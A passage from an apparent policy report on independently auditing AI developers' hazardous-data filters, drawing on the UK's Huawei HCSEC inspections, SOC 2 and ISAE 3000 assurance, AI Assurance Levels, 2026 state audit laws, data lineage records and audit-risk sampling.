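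HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed because it didn't have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts needed for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and finished sending it during 2017, three months early, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so HCSEC had spent about six years reviewing incomplete code. Huawei's explanation may be innocent, but a supplier could have used the same arrangement to withhold code it wanted to hide.

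Even with the complete code, HCSEC couldn't reproduce Huawei's binaries. Huawei studied four products from different parts of its range at the request of the NCSC and HCSEC, and the problem affected all of them. HCSEC then looked for the causes, which the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes in detail:

- Huawei built its software on virtual machines that still contained source code and other files from earlier builds, some of them irrelevant to the product.
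- Some of its compilers were non-deterministic, so the same source code could produce different binaries. Others changed how they optimised the code according to settings on the machine.
- Components with the same version number could contain significantly different code, and some components went back to an older version when the product as a whole moved to a newer one.
- Many tools were long out of support, and HCSEC couldn't easily recreate many of the build environments in Banbury.

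The NCSC's predecessor had demanded better control of all this in 2010. HCSEC described many of the same problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

HCSEC and Huawei tried to repair the build process for the four products. They succeeded with one, a piece of equipment at the operator's end of a broadband network, but no British operator could install the repaired version because it depended on other software versions not used in Britain. In 2018 the Board had expected all of Huawei's products in Britain to have repeatable builds by the middle of 2020. A year later HCSEC and the NCSC had agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch. The table shows their progress.

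| Year of work | Products evaluated | Binary equivalence | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Repeatable build for one of four trial products | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No operator could use that build; checks on the other three unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | HCSEC had verified eight builds | Limited assurance, limited progress |
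| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds met the NCSC's requirement | No overall improvement in quality, but progress on individual faults |

The 2021 report doesn't make clear whether the eight builds from 2020 were the same as the eight from the year before. Huawei had also promised binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that the improvement would last, because Huawei was treating each build as a special project for Britain. Good software companies get repeatable builds as a by-product of their normal process.

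Binary equivalence shows only that inspectors are reading the right code. As the HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out in 2019, it gives no assurance that the code is secure or well written. An auditor of training data similarly needs to know that the released model came from the filtered corpus.

### Limited assurance

In its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board accepted HCSEC's assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it lowered this to "limited assurance". The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn* called the 2018 report an escalation, since three earlier ones had concluded that the risks were under control. But one of the Board's two main reasons for the change, the missing code and unrepeatable builds, wasn't new. The Board says it had already described these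 problems in 2017, so anyone who read only that year's more favourable conclusion would have missed the most important gap in the evidence.

The other reason was that many Huawei products used an old operating system made by another company. That company's normal support would end in 2020, but Huawei intended to keep some of those products in service for longer. A flaw in any one program running on the system could also give an attacker control of everything else running on it.

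The 2019 report was harsher, finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. HCSEC had compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The second was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The first contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the second, but some of the remaining code had ten publicly known vulnerabilities, the oldest from 2006.

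HCSEC also checked whether programmers followed Huawei's own rule against certain unsafe memory-handling functions. In one group of functions, about 11 percent of the calls in the finished binary were to the unsafe kind. In the source code, HCSEC found places where someone had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. An inspector searching the source code for forbidden names would have missed these, so there is good reason to examine what a process produces as well as its instructions. The NCSC thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

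The NCSC didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, which were basic mistakes that many kinds of attacker could exploit. Huawei (2019) claimed that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors", meaning secret ways in. The report couldn't rule out backdoors, because the NCSC's opinion covered only the faults that HCSEC had found, and the NCSC had said it couldn't be confident that HCSEC was examining the code in use. A hostile state also might not have needed to plant a backdoor when so many ordinary vulnerabilities were available.

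The Board said that limited assurance was a judgment about whether anyone could manage the risks over the long term, and didn't mean British networks had become more vulnerable. HCSEC's reports helped operators plan their defences, and the NCSC said it could offer even limited assurance only because HCSEC had made the defects fairly well understood.

### The 5G decision and the centre's future

Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the 2019 report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security that any national government had made. But the Board couldn't tell operators what to buy, and it didn't supervise the $2 billion, five-year overhaul of software engineering that Huawei had promised in response to the criticism. The NCSC had more influence. In an extreme case, it could direct Huawei on how to repair equipment already in Britain, as it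 did once in 2019.

The poor findings didn't lead directly to a ban. In January 2020 the government advised operators on using equipment from high-risk suppliers. One condition for using it was that the NCSC had a plan to manage each supplier's risks. Its plan for Huawei included HCSEC's continued work.

The government changed its policy on 14 July 2020 and decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Two months earlier the United States had tightened its sanctions on the company. Huawei had already begun replacing American parts, and the NCSC feared that, under the new rules, it and HCSEC would no longer be able to provide enough assurance for some products. The Board had no part in the decision. Years of bad reports may well have influenced ministers, but the NCSC's stated concern was about what HCSEC would be able to check in future, not the faults it had already found.

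American sanctions also affected HCSEC. It was part of Huawei's British company, which the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2019, and it had trouble buying some of the tools it needed. On 1 November 2020, with the NCSC's agreement, Huawei moved HCSEC to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited. Huawei still owned this company indirectly, but it wasn't on the blacklist.

In June 2021 HCSEC was still operating, and Huawei had confirmed it would keep the existing model for the rest of that year. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products, and it thought a telecoms security bill then before Parliament would change the context for HCSEC's work. The 2021 report does not specify what would happen to HCSEC after 2021. The NCSC still considered it essential while Huawei equipment remained in British networks. Even with Huawei removed from 5G,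 HCSEC would have other equipment to inspect, such as broadband equipment, though its work would presumably shrink as operators replaced that too.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the arrangement

Long-term access was the arrangement's greatest strength. HCSEC had time to try rebuilding the products, which is how it found that parts of the code were missing. A team that visited for a week could have reported on the incomplete code without noticing. HCSEC could also compare successive versions of the same software to see whether Huawei had made the improvements it promised.

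The NCSC's most effective check was simple. In June 2018 the Board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, where Huawei's staff explained how they kept track of software components and gave some evidence that they followed the procedure. The NCSC then chose a component itself, OpenSSL, and had specific searches run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed an unmanageable number of approved versions, some unsupported or known to be vulnerable. An auditor of a training-data filter could similarly hear the developer's account, then choose a source at random and ask to see its records on the live system.

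The Board also showed that a company can accept severe public criticism from inspectors it pays for. Its members, including those from Huawei, unanimously agreed each annual report from 2018 to 2021, and none of the reports had a secret annex. The reports gave numbers and causes but withheld a few sensitive details, such as the name of the outdated operating system. A training-data centre could likewise publish a filter's recall and the number of sources it missed without identifying any hazardous document.

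Huawei's funding doesn't seem to have softened HCSEC's findings. HCSEC's budget was 60 percent larger in 2018 than in 2017, although part of the increase paid for a move to new premises. Huawei had a strong reason to keep paying, because the government made the use of the company's equipment in Britain conditional on HCSEC's work. Unless a law or its largest customers required an audit, an AI developer would have no such reason and could close its centre after a bad report.

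The government was supposed to be free to choose what HCSEC examined, but in its 2021 report the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that "a contractual matter", connected with uncertainty over the new bill, had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products. The Board didn't explain the dispute or say which products HCSEC had been unable to examine. Huawei said it understood the Board's position, which is not a promise to prevent the problem from happening again.

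The most serious disappointment is that Huawei's methods improved so little. It did repair individual faults. In 2020 it dealt effectively with every vulnerability HCSEC reported, and by the end of that year about three quarters of the circuit boards with the old operating system had been upgraded, replaced, or had reached the end of their supported life. But the NCSC still saw no overall improvement in quality, ten years after it first asked for better control of the build process. One repair in 2019 introduced a new weakness, a command that switched off a product's extra layers of protection.

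An AI developer could respond to an audit in the same way. If the auditor found 50 hazardous documents in a filtered corpus, the developer could delete those 50 and leave the filter unchanged. The auditor would then have to test the filter again on text that neither side had used before.

HCSEC was also supposed to help Huawei improve its engineering. Its staff helped with repairs that they later checked, which created a self-review threat. HCSEC's reports stayed critical, so the harm was probably small, but a new centre could avoid the problem by leaving such advice to someone else.

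### Features for a training-data centre

A centre for auditing training data could copy HCSEC's building almost exactly. British security officials judged the building secure enough for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code. A similar building could easily hold filter code, word lists and job logs. The corpus could stay on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's data did when the news publishers searched it.

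The rule on simultaneous reporting would also work well if customers received less detail. HCSEC told operators about vulnerabilities so that they could protect their networks. A developer's customers can't do much about a missed document on growing a pathogen, and sending them the details would spread the hazard. Customers could receive the filter's error rates, while only the government and the developer learned which documents it had missed.

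HCSEC's deadlines would need to be much shorter for AI audits. A developer with 30 days to hand over source code could release its model before the inspectors received the filter code. An audit centre could instead keep a permanent copy of the filter code and receive each change as the developer made it.

A developer could reduce inspectors' work by using one filter for all its models. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station because four operators were using different versions. Inspectors would face the same problem if every AI model had its own word list and threshold. A shared filter would let them build on earlier work, although they would still have to check that the filter suited each new corpus.

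HCSEC's government-funded independence audit and government-approved inspection plan are worth keeping in a centre for training data. The law should guarantee that inspectors can choose what to examine, so that a contract dispute couldn't restrict them. A regulator should also be able to block a model's release until the developer has corrected the filter and the centre has retested it. Huawei had been selling equipment in Britain for years before HCSEC opened, and replacing that equipment was slow and expensive. A training-data centre could avoid this problem by inspecting the filter before training began.

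## Controls reports and data lineage that tie a filter to a training run

HCSEC tried to establish binary equivalence by rebuilding Huawei's software and comparing the files. An auditor can't check a language model that way, because retraining it would be very expensive and would produce slightly different weights even from identical data. The auditor has to work from records of what the developer did. Accountants already examine such records at technology companies, and they could do the same for a filtering pipeline. To connect the filter to a particular model, an auditor would also need data lineage, the record that traces each source file to the training run.

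### SOC 2 reports

A bank that keeps customer records on a cloud company's servers can't easily inspect them, so it often asks the cloud company for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches a particular failure, such as a rule that a second person must approve every change to a program. The accountant judges the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

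The accountant tests claims made by the company's managers. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), in the fullest version managers describe the system and state in writing that the description is accurate, that the controls suit their purpose and that the controls worked. The accountant gives an opinion on these statements and lists the tests and their results.

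The Journal of Accountancy points out that not every report covers whether the controls worked. A Type I report describes the controls and their design at one date, while a Type II report also covers how they operated over a period. *SOC 2 Guidance Observations and Attestation Update* (Schellman, 2011) traces this distinction to the original guidance. For a filter, a Type I report could show that the developer had a sensible procedure on 1 March, and a Type II report could show that it followed the procedure from January to June. That period would have to include the dates on which the developer filtered the data and trained the model. A Type II report whose period began in spring would provide no evidence about a corpus filtered the previous winter.

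A SOC 2 report needs to cover only one of the five categories, so a developer could truthfully advertise a clean report that covered security and did not examine the filter. Processing integrity is the most relevant category for a filter because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

Managers can also leave out controls that another company operates for them. A developer that bought ready-filtered text could exclude the supplier's filter, and the accountant wouldn't test it. The accountants' separate report on cybersecurity has a stricter rule that makes managers responsible for every control in their programme, including those that outside firms perform. A report on filtering would do better to follow that rule, because developers get their data from many sources.

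Only the company and people who know the system well enough, including customers, business partners and regulators, may use a SOC 2 report. A SOC 3 report is a summary for everyone else that leaves out the detailed list of controls. Amazon and Microsoft publish theirs, according to Sensiba's *Why You Can't Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*. The same split would suit a filter, because the full test results might reveal the threshold or part of the word list. The public summary would still need to state which data sources the accountant covered and whether any tests failed, or readers would learn little more from it than from OpenAI's one sentence on gpt-oss.

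### ISAE 3000 engagements

A developer could also hire an auditor under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than past financial results. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote it for accountants, but other competent practitioners can use it if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. The auditor can bring in an expert from another field, such as a biologist.

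IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the filter ran on every source. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A reader could easily mistake this for a positive opinion, but the auditor may have missed problems that more work would have found. The standard does require limited assurance work to add more than a trivial amount of confidence.

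In the Huawei reports, the Oversight Board used "limited assurance" to express its low confidence in Huawei's engineering after years of close inspection. Under ISAE 3000, the term refers to a level of assurance that the auditor and client choose before the work starts, so even a product with no faults could receive it.

The standard also separates attestation engagements, in which the developer measures its own filter and the auditor checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the auditor measures the filter. A direct engagement would be better for measuring recall, because a developer might choose easy test documents. Attestation is probably good enough for document counts, which the auditor can recompute from logs.

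Under either arrangement, an omission counts as a misstatement, whether or not it was deliberate. A developer that reported 98 percent recall but left out a batch of journals that had skipped the filter could fail the audit even if the 98 percent was correct. If an auditor can't get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion wouldn't be enough to address the problem, the auditor has to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

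The main obstacle is the lack of agreed criteria. An auditor needs a benchmark to judge a claim, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives a reporting framework from a recognised organisation as an example. Companies that report their carbon emissions have such frameworks, but a developer that says it removed weapons-relevant biology would first have to define the subjects covered, the recall it claims and the documents used to measure that recall.

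Until someone writes those criteria, a developer could start with agreed-upon procedures, which ISAE 3000 doesn't count as assurance. The developer and its customers would agree on a list of tests, such as rerunning the filter on 200 files. The auditor would run them and report the results without drawing a conclusion.

### Three controls for a filtering pipeline

Neither SOC 2 nor ISAE 3000 includes controls for a hazardous-data filter. The table lists three controls a developer could adopt and the evidence an auditor would want for each.

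| Control | Evidence of its design at one date | Test of its operation over a period |
|---|---|---|
| The training system rejects any file that isn't on the list of files the filter produced | The rule in the training code | Submit a harmless unfiltered file to a copy of the system; trace files from the training log back to the filter log |
| A second person must approve any change to the word list, classifier, threshold or exempt sources, after a new test of recall | The written procedure and the list of people who can change settings | Compare the settings of every filtering job with the approved version, and the date of each approval with the date of the job |
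| After each job, biologists read a random sample of the documents the filter kept, and the developer pauses training if they find too many hazardous ones | The sample size, the limit and the instructions to readers | Check how the software drew the samples; have an independent biologist reread some; review what happened each time the readers exceeded the limit |

To test the first control, the auditor has to pick files from the training log and trace them back to the filter's log. An auditor who started from the filter's log would miss any file that bypassed the filter, because that file would not appear there.

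The second control is the easiest to test thoroughly because software can compare the settings of every job in the period instead of a sample. The auditor should check exemptions most closely, since an engineer under pressure to finish a training run is more likely to exempt a slow source than to rewrite the classifier.

The third control depends on judgment. Two biologists may disagree about whether a paper on growing viruses for vaccines is hazardous, so the auditor has to report how often the independent reader disagreed with the developer's reader. If the readers never found enough hazardous documents to exceed the limit, nobody will know whether the developer would have paused training.

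### What a clean report would not show

All three controls could work perfectly even if the filter missed many hazardous documents. Suppose a developer used the "influenza" query from the OpenMined trial as its filter for influenza research. The training system would accept only files searched with the query, and nobody would change the query without approval. The biologists' sample probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. If one document in 10,000 was hazardous before filtering and the query found 57 percent of the hazardous documents, the other 43 percent would remain in the corpus, but a sample of 500 kept documents would contain one only about 2 percent of the time. The accountant would therefore have no control failures to report.

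The developer could avoid this by including the filter's performance in the criteria. A control might require the filter to find at least 95 percent of the hazardous documents in a labelled set that outsiders chose and the developer had never seen. The accountant would then have to report low recall as a failure, although the quality of the labelled set would still limit how reliable the opinion was.

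A controls report covers only the system that managers describe in it. If they describe only the pipeline for web pages, the accountant can give a clean opinion on it without looking at textbooks that another team generated with a model.

### AI Assurance Levels and training data

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole AI companies. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on what the company says. The table lists the parts relevant to training data and their cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain. When they gave dates for the top two levels, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

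| Level | Length | Access to training data and records | Estimated cost | Ready, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Company statements about how it trained the model | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Subsets of the data; samples of training logs; records of computing use | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
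| AAL-3, high | Several years | The training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The training data; logs that reveal tampering; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and concede that some other fields wouldn't count it as an audit. An AAL-1 audit adds very little support for a claim about filtering, because the auditor would have only the company's statement about training. A carefully worded Type II report on the filter would be stronger evidence, even though AAL-1 includes direct tests of the model.

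AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, could support a real test of a filter, depending on who selects the "subsets of training data". If the auditor draws files at random from the training log, a few hundred can reveal a serious gap. If the developer selects the files, they show little more than the developer's ability to produce some clean ones. An AAL-2 audit also wouldn't detect undisclosed training runs or a long-running effort to hide something.

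At AAL-2, an auditor would also develop a statistical signature of the model to confirm that the company had deployed the same model it submitted for audit. The auditor would still have to connect that model to its training data.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. Auditors checking a filter would then treat any data source without a log as unfiltered.

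### Audit laws and the White House accord

In early July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent annual audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

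The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, sets out the audit in detail. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. The auditor checks whether they followed it, assesses their internal controls and can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

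The bill's audit section contains no duty concerning training data, but if a developer's framework lists filtering as a way of reducing biological risk, the auditor has to check that the developer did it and could reasonably demand the job logs. A developer could avoid this by leaving filtering out of its framework and mentioning it only in a blog post. Even then, the bill prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

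Two other provisions would limit an Illinois audit of a filter. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model that people can find in similar form elsewhere. Since most of a web crawl is public text, a developer could argue that many of the documents its filter missed don't count toward that risk. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but this duty doesn't cover the corpus or the filter logs.

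California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls one of them, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent safety assessments. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free not to use one. It doesn't mention training data, and it has the agency consider how well auditors can assess a system or model "in operation", so a corpus audit is unlikely to be a priority. Developers do have one reason to volunteer, which is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can take into account an audit that followed a recognised standard.

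The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state AI law. Registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they audit it. The bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that earlier drafts also banned this for 12 months after the audit. The longer ban would have been useful for filter audits, since an auditor hoping for a job at the developer has a reason to be lenient.

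The White House accord comes closest to the language of a controls report. Its signatories promise internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, in areas including biosecurity and chemical threats. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether these controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team would also check the controls, and a board committee would receive both sets of findings.

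A Type II report addresses almost the same question, but it needs written criteria, a stated period and a signed statement from managers. The accord leaves all three to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord covers monitoring "during training and deployment", but a developer filters its data before training. A company could reasonably treat its filter as one of the controls against biological risk and have it audited, but it could also keep its promise without doing so.

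### Tracing a file from its source to the model

Good lineage records let an auditor start with a released model and work back to the original text. The developer would need to keep five kinds of record:

- a hash, or short fingerprint, of every data file before and after each processing step
- the exact version of the filter code, word list, classifier and threshold that each job used
- a log of each job, with the hashes of the files that went in and came out and the number of documents and tokens in each
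- a log of which files, and which parts of them, the training run read at each step
- a hash of each checkpoint, including the one the developer released.

The auditor first confirms that the released weights match the hash of the final checkpoint, then uses the training log to identify the files used in training. For any of those files, the auditor looks up its hash in the filter's log to find the original file and filter settings, then runs the filter again. If the records are accurate, the output should match the file used in training.

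A match may not be exact if a classifier did the filtering. Tiny differences between processors can push a borderline document's score above the threshold, and one extra document changes the hash of the whole file. The auditor should therefore compare lists of documents and look into any large difference.

At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 100,000 files would take up about 3 megabytes. A hash doesn't reveal what is in a file, but someone who has an identical copy could compute its hash and learn that the developer used it. A developer worried about copyright claims could add a secret value to each file before hashing it and give that value only to the auditor.

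The developer writes all these records, which is the main weakness of the method. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but it can't prove that the log was true when it was written. Sending the auditor a hash of the log every day during training would make a false log much harder to produce, because the developer would have to plan any deception in advance and couldn't rewrite the log after learning what the auditor wanted to see.

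### Reconciling the token counts

Suppose a developer starts with 15 trillion tokens in 100,000 equal-sized files, and its filter removes 0.5 percent of the text, or 75 billion tokens. The training run should then use 14.925 trillion distinct tokens. The table compares this case with the records that would result if 1 percent of the files had bypassed the filter, assuming those files held an average amount of hazardous text.

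| Trillions of tokens | All files filtered | 1 percent of files bypassed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| In the original corpus | 15.000 | 15.000 |
| Entered the filter | 15.000 | 14.850 |
| Removed by the filter | 0.075 | 0.07425 |
| Left the filter | 14.925 | 14.77575 |
| Distinct tokens read in training | 14.925 | 14.92575 |

An auditor who looked only at the last row would almost certainly miss the problem, because the two totals differ by only 750 million tokens, or one in 20,000. Ordinary bookkeeping can produce a bigger gap. For example, many developers insert a marker token between documents, and at the average document length in *Deep Ignorance*, 15 trillion tokens would need about 12 billion markers.

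The gap is much easier to see when token counts are compared between stages. In the second case, 150 billion more tokens reached the training run than left the filter, a difference of 1 percent. The auditor therefore needs separate counts, all from the same tokenizer, of the tokens that entered the filter, left it and reached the training run.

If the developer's logs are incomplete or unreliable, the auditor can check directly whether the training files were filtered by picking 200 of them at random and running the filter on them again. The filter should remove almost nothing from a file it has already processed, whereas it would remove about 600 documents from an average unfiltered file.

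If 1 percent of files bypassed the filter, an auditor checking the sample of 200 files would catch at least one of them about 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^200). A sample of 300 would raise this to 95 percent. If only one file in 1,000 had bypassed the filter, the auditor would catch one in a sample of 200 just 18 percent of the time, which would be a serious weakness if those files were the licensed biology journals.

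The test also takes little compute. The 200 files hold 30 billion tokens, which the *Deep Ignorance* filter could process in about two hours on the 80 processors its developers used. The auditor should choose the files only after receiving the full list of hashes, so that the developer can't clean the selected ones first. Because the test reuses the developer's own filter, it shows only whether the filter ran, and it will usually miss any hazardous document that the filter missed the first time.

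### Open records at Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, shows that a developer can keep records like these. For its Olmo models, it publishes the weights, training data, data preparation code, training code and many intermediate checkpoints. For early Olmo models, it also published a file giving the order of the training data and a short program that displays the text in any numbered batch, so an outsider can read what the model was trained on at a chosen step.

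Ai2's filters deal mostly with text quality and duplicates, so Olmo is a better example of record-keeping than of removing weapons-relevant text. A developer with secret data could keep the same records and show them only to an auditor, but then the public could not check them, as it can with Ai2's.

### Gaps in the records

A developer's records may omit data added late in training. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, was trained on a main corpus of about 6 trillion tokens and then on a more selective mix of about 100 billion. A log of such a run could cover 98 percent of the training data and still omit an entire stage. Checkpoint hashes help auditors detect this, because each stage should start from the checkpoint that ended the previous one. If the hashes differ, the developer changed the model between the two stages and didn't record how.

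Synthetic data causes a different problem because it has no original source to trace. A language model may have written it after the main filtering job finished. That model might have learned from unfiltered text, or the developer might have asked it to rewrite documents that the filter would have removed. A rewritten document has a new hash and may contain none of the listed terms. The developer should run the filter on all synthetic data. The records should identify the model that wrote each batch, its instructions and any documents it worked from.

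Repeated data makes the totals harder to reconcile. If the developer in the example used 100 billion tokens of scientific text four times, the run would process 15.225 trillion tokens in total, more than entered the filter. The comparison therefore has to use distinct tokens, with repetitions counted separately. Repetition also makes a missed document matter more, because the model is trained on it several times.

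Even when the records are complete, an auditor can't confirm them by reproducing the training run exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps affects the answer. If a machine rounds every sum to a whole number, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which rounds up to 1, and the total is 101. Training spreads billions of such sums over thousands of processors, which don't always finish in the same order, and the small differences grow as training continues.

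An auditor could instead rerun a few hundred steps from a saved checkpoint, using the files in the log, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. A large discrepancy would suggest that the log was wrong. But the auditor has to allow for rounding differences, and swapping a handful of documents might change the weights no more than rounding does. Cryptographic proofs of training could in principle detect even a small swap, but they still take far too much computation for models of this size.

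## Audit risk, materiality and sampling in trillions of tokens

A developer's records can show that its filter ran on every file, but not how many hazardous documents the filter missed. To estimate that, an auditor has to examine the remaining text, which is far too much to read in full. Financial auditors have the same problem with a large retailer, which may record hundreds of millions of sales a year. They give an opinion on its accounts after checking a tiny fraction of those sales.

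The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Even with this assurance, the audit opinion is not a guarantee, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. How much the auditor has to check depends on what counts as material and how much risk of a wrong opinion is acceptable.

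### How much error is material

A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British version of the international standard on materiality, leaves the threshold to the auditor's judgment. Auditors often start from a percentage of some total, such as 5 percent of a manufacturer's pre-tax profit. On a profit of €100 million, errors totaling less than €5 million would usually be immaterial.

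The same 5 percent makes no sense for a corpus. At 1,000 tokens per document, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds 15 billion documents, and 5 percent of those is 750 million. It is better to start from the number of hazardous documents before filtering. Suppose there were 30,000 and the filter removed 28,500. Its recall is 95 percent, and the 1,500 documents it missed are one in every 10 million documents in the corpus.

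Whether 1,500 documents are material depends on who relies on the claim. A government deciding whether to allow a release wants to know if the model could give real help to someone making a weapon. The number of documents is only a proxy for that, as profit is for a company's health.

A misstatement can also be material because of its nature. A small bribe to an official may matter more to investors than a much larger error in valuing office furniture. In a corpus, one complete method for making a pathogen more transmissible could matter more than a thousand textbook chapters on viruses. The Financial Reporting Council concedes that auditors can't practicably design tests to detect every misstatement of this kind, but it requires a lower threshold for particular classes of items where smaller errors would influence users. An auditor of a filter could likewise tolerate some missed documents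 on general subjects but none on a short list of the most dangerous ones.

Small errors can also add up. If ten data sources each contained 200 missed documents, every source would be well under a limit of 1,500, but the corpus would contain 2,000. To allow for this, financial auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality. An auditor with a limit of 1,500 might plan tests that can detect 1,000.

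### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. Auditors commonly express it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

| Risk | In a company's accounts | In a filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | A material error arises before any controls apply | A source contains a material amount of hazardous text before filtering |
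| Control | The company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error | The filter and the checks around it leave a material amount in the corpus |
| Detection | The auditor's tests miss the error | The auditor's searches and samples miss the remaining hazardous text |

The auditor can change only detection risk, since inherent risk and control risk exist whether or not anyone does an audit. So the auditor estimates those two to work out how thorough the tests have to be.

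IFAC describes audit risk only as a function of these components. The model that multiplies them appears in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States. *AS 2315* divides detection risk into the chance that the auditor's broader tests miss an error and the chance that a detailed check of individual items then misses it too. The PCAOB says the model isn't meant to be a formula covering every factor, though some auditors find it useful for planning.

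Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 percent audit risk for an archive of virology journals. The archive almost certainly contained hazardous papers, so the auditor would set inherent risk at 1. If the auditor thinks the filter had a 50 percent chance of leaving a material amount behind, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 10 percent. For an archive of recipes, inherent risk might be 2 percent. With the same filter, audit risk would be 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent, even without testing, so the auditor could spend the time on the journals.

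The 50 percent in this example is a guess. Financial auditors have long experience of how company controls fail, but nobody has comparable experience with hazardous-data filters. A cautious auditor would set control risk at 100 percent, which assumes the filter catches nothing, until tests showed that it worked. Detection risk for the journals would then have to be 5 percent.

In the PCAOB's model, the last factor is the chance of missing an error that the controls and the other tests have already missed. Hazardous documents that get past a filter are unusual. They may be in a less common language, use slang for a laboratory technique or discuss a subject that the filter's designers never considered. An auditor's classifier that misses 10 percent of hazardous documents on a standard test set might miss 60 percent of these. Using 10 percent in the model would then understate the audit risk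 by a factor of six.

### Why a random sample has to be so large

If a share p of the documents is hazardous, the chance that n randomly chosen documents include none of them is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the chance of including none has to be 0.05, so np is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The sample therefore needs about 3/p documents.

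In a PCAOB example that fits this rule, an auditor who checks 60 items and finds no failures may conclude that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed 5 percent, which is 3 ÷ 60. That limit is low enough for checking whether managers approve invoices.

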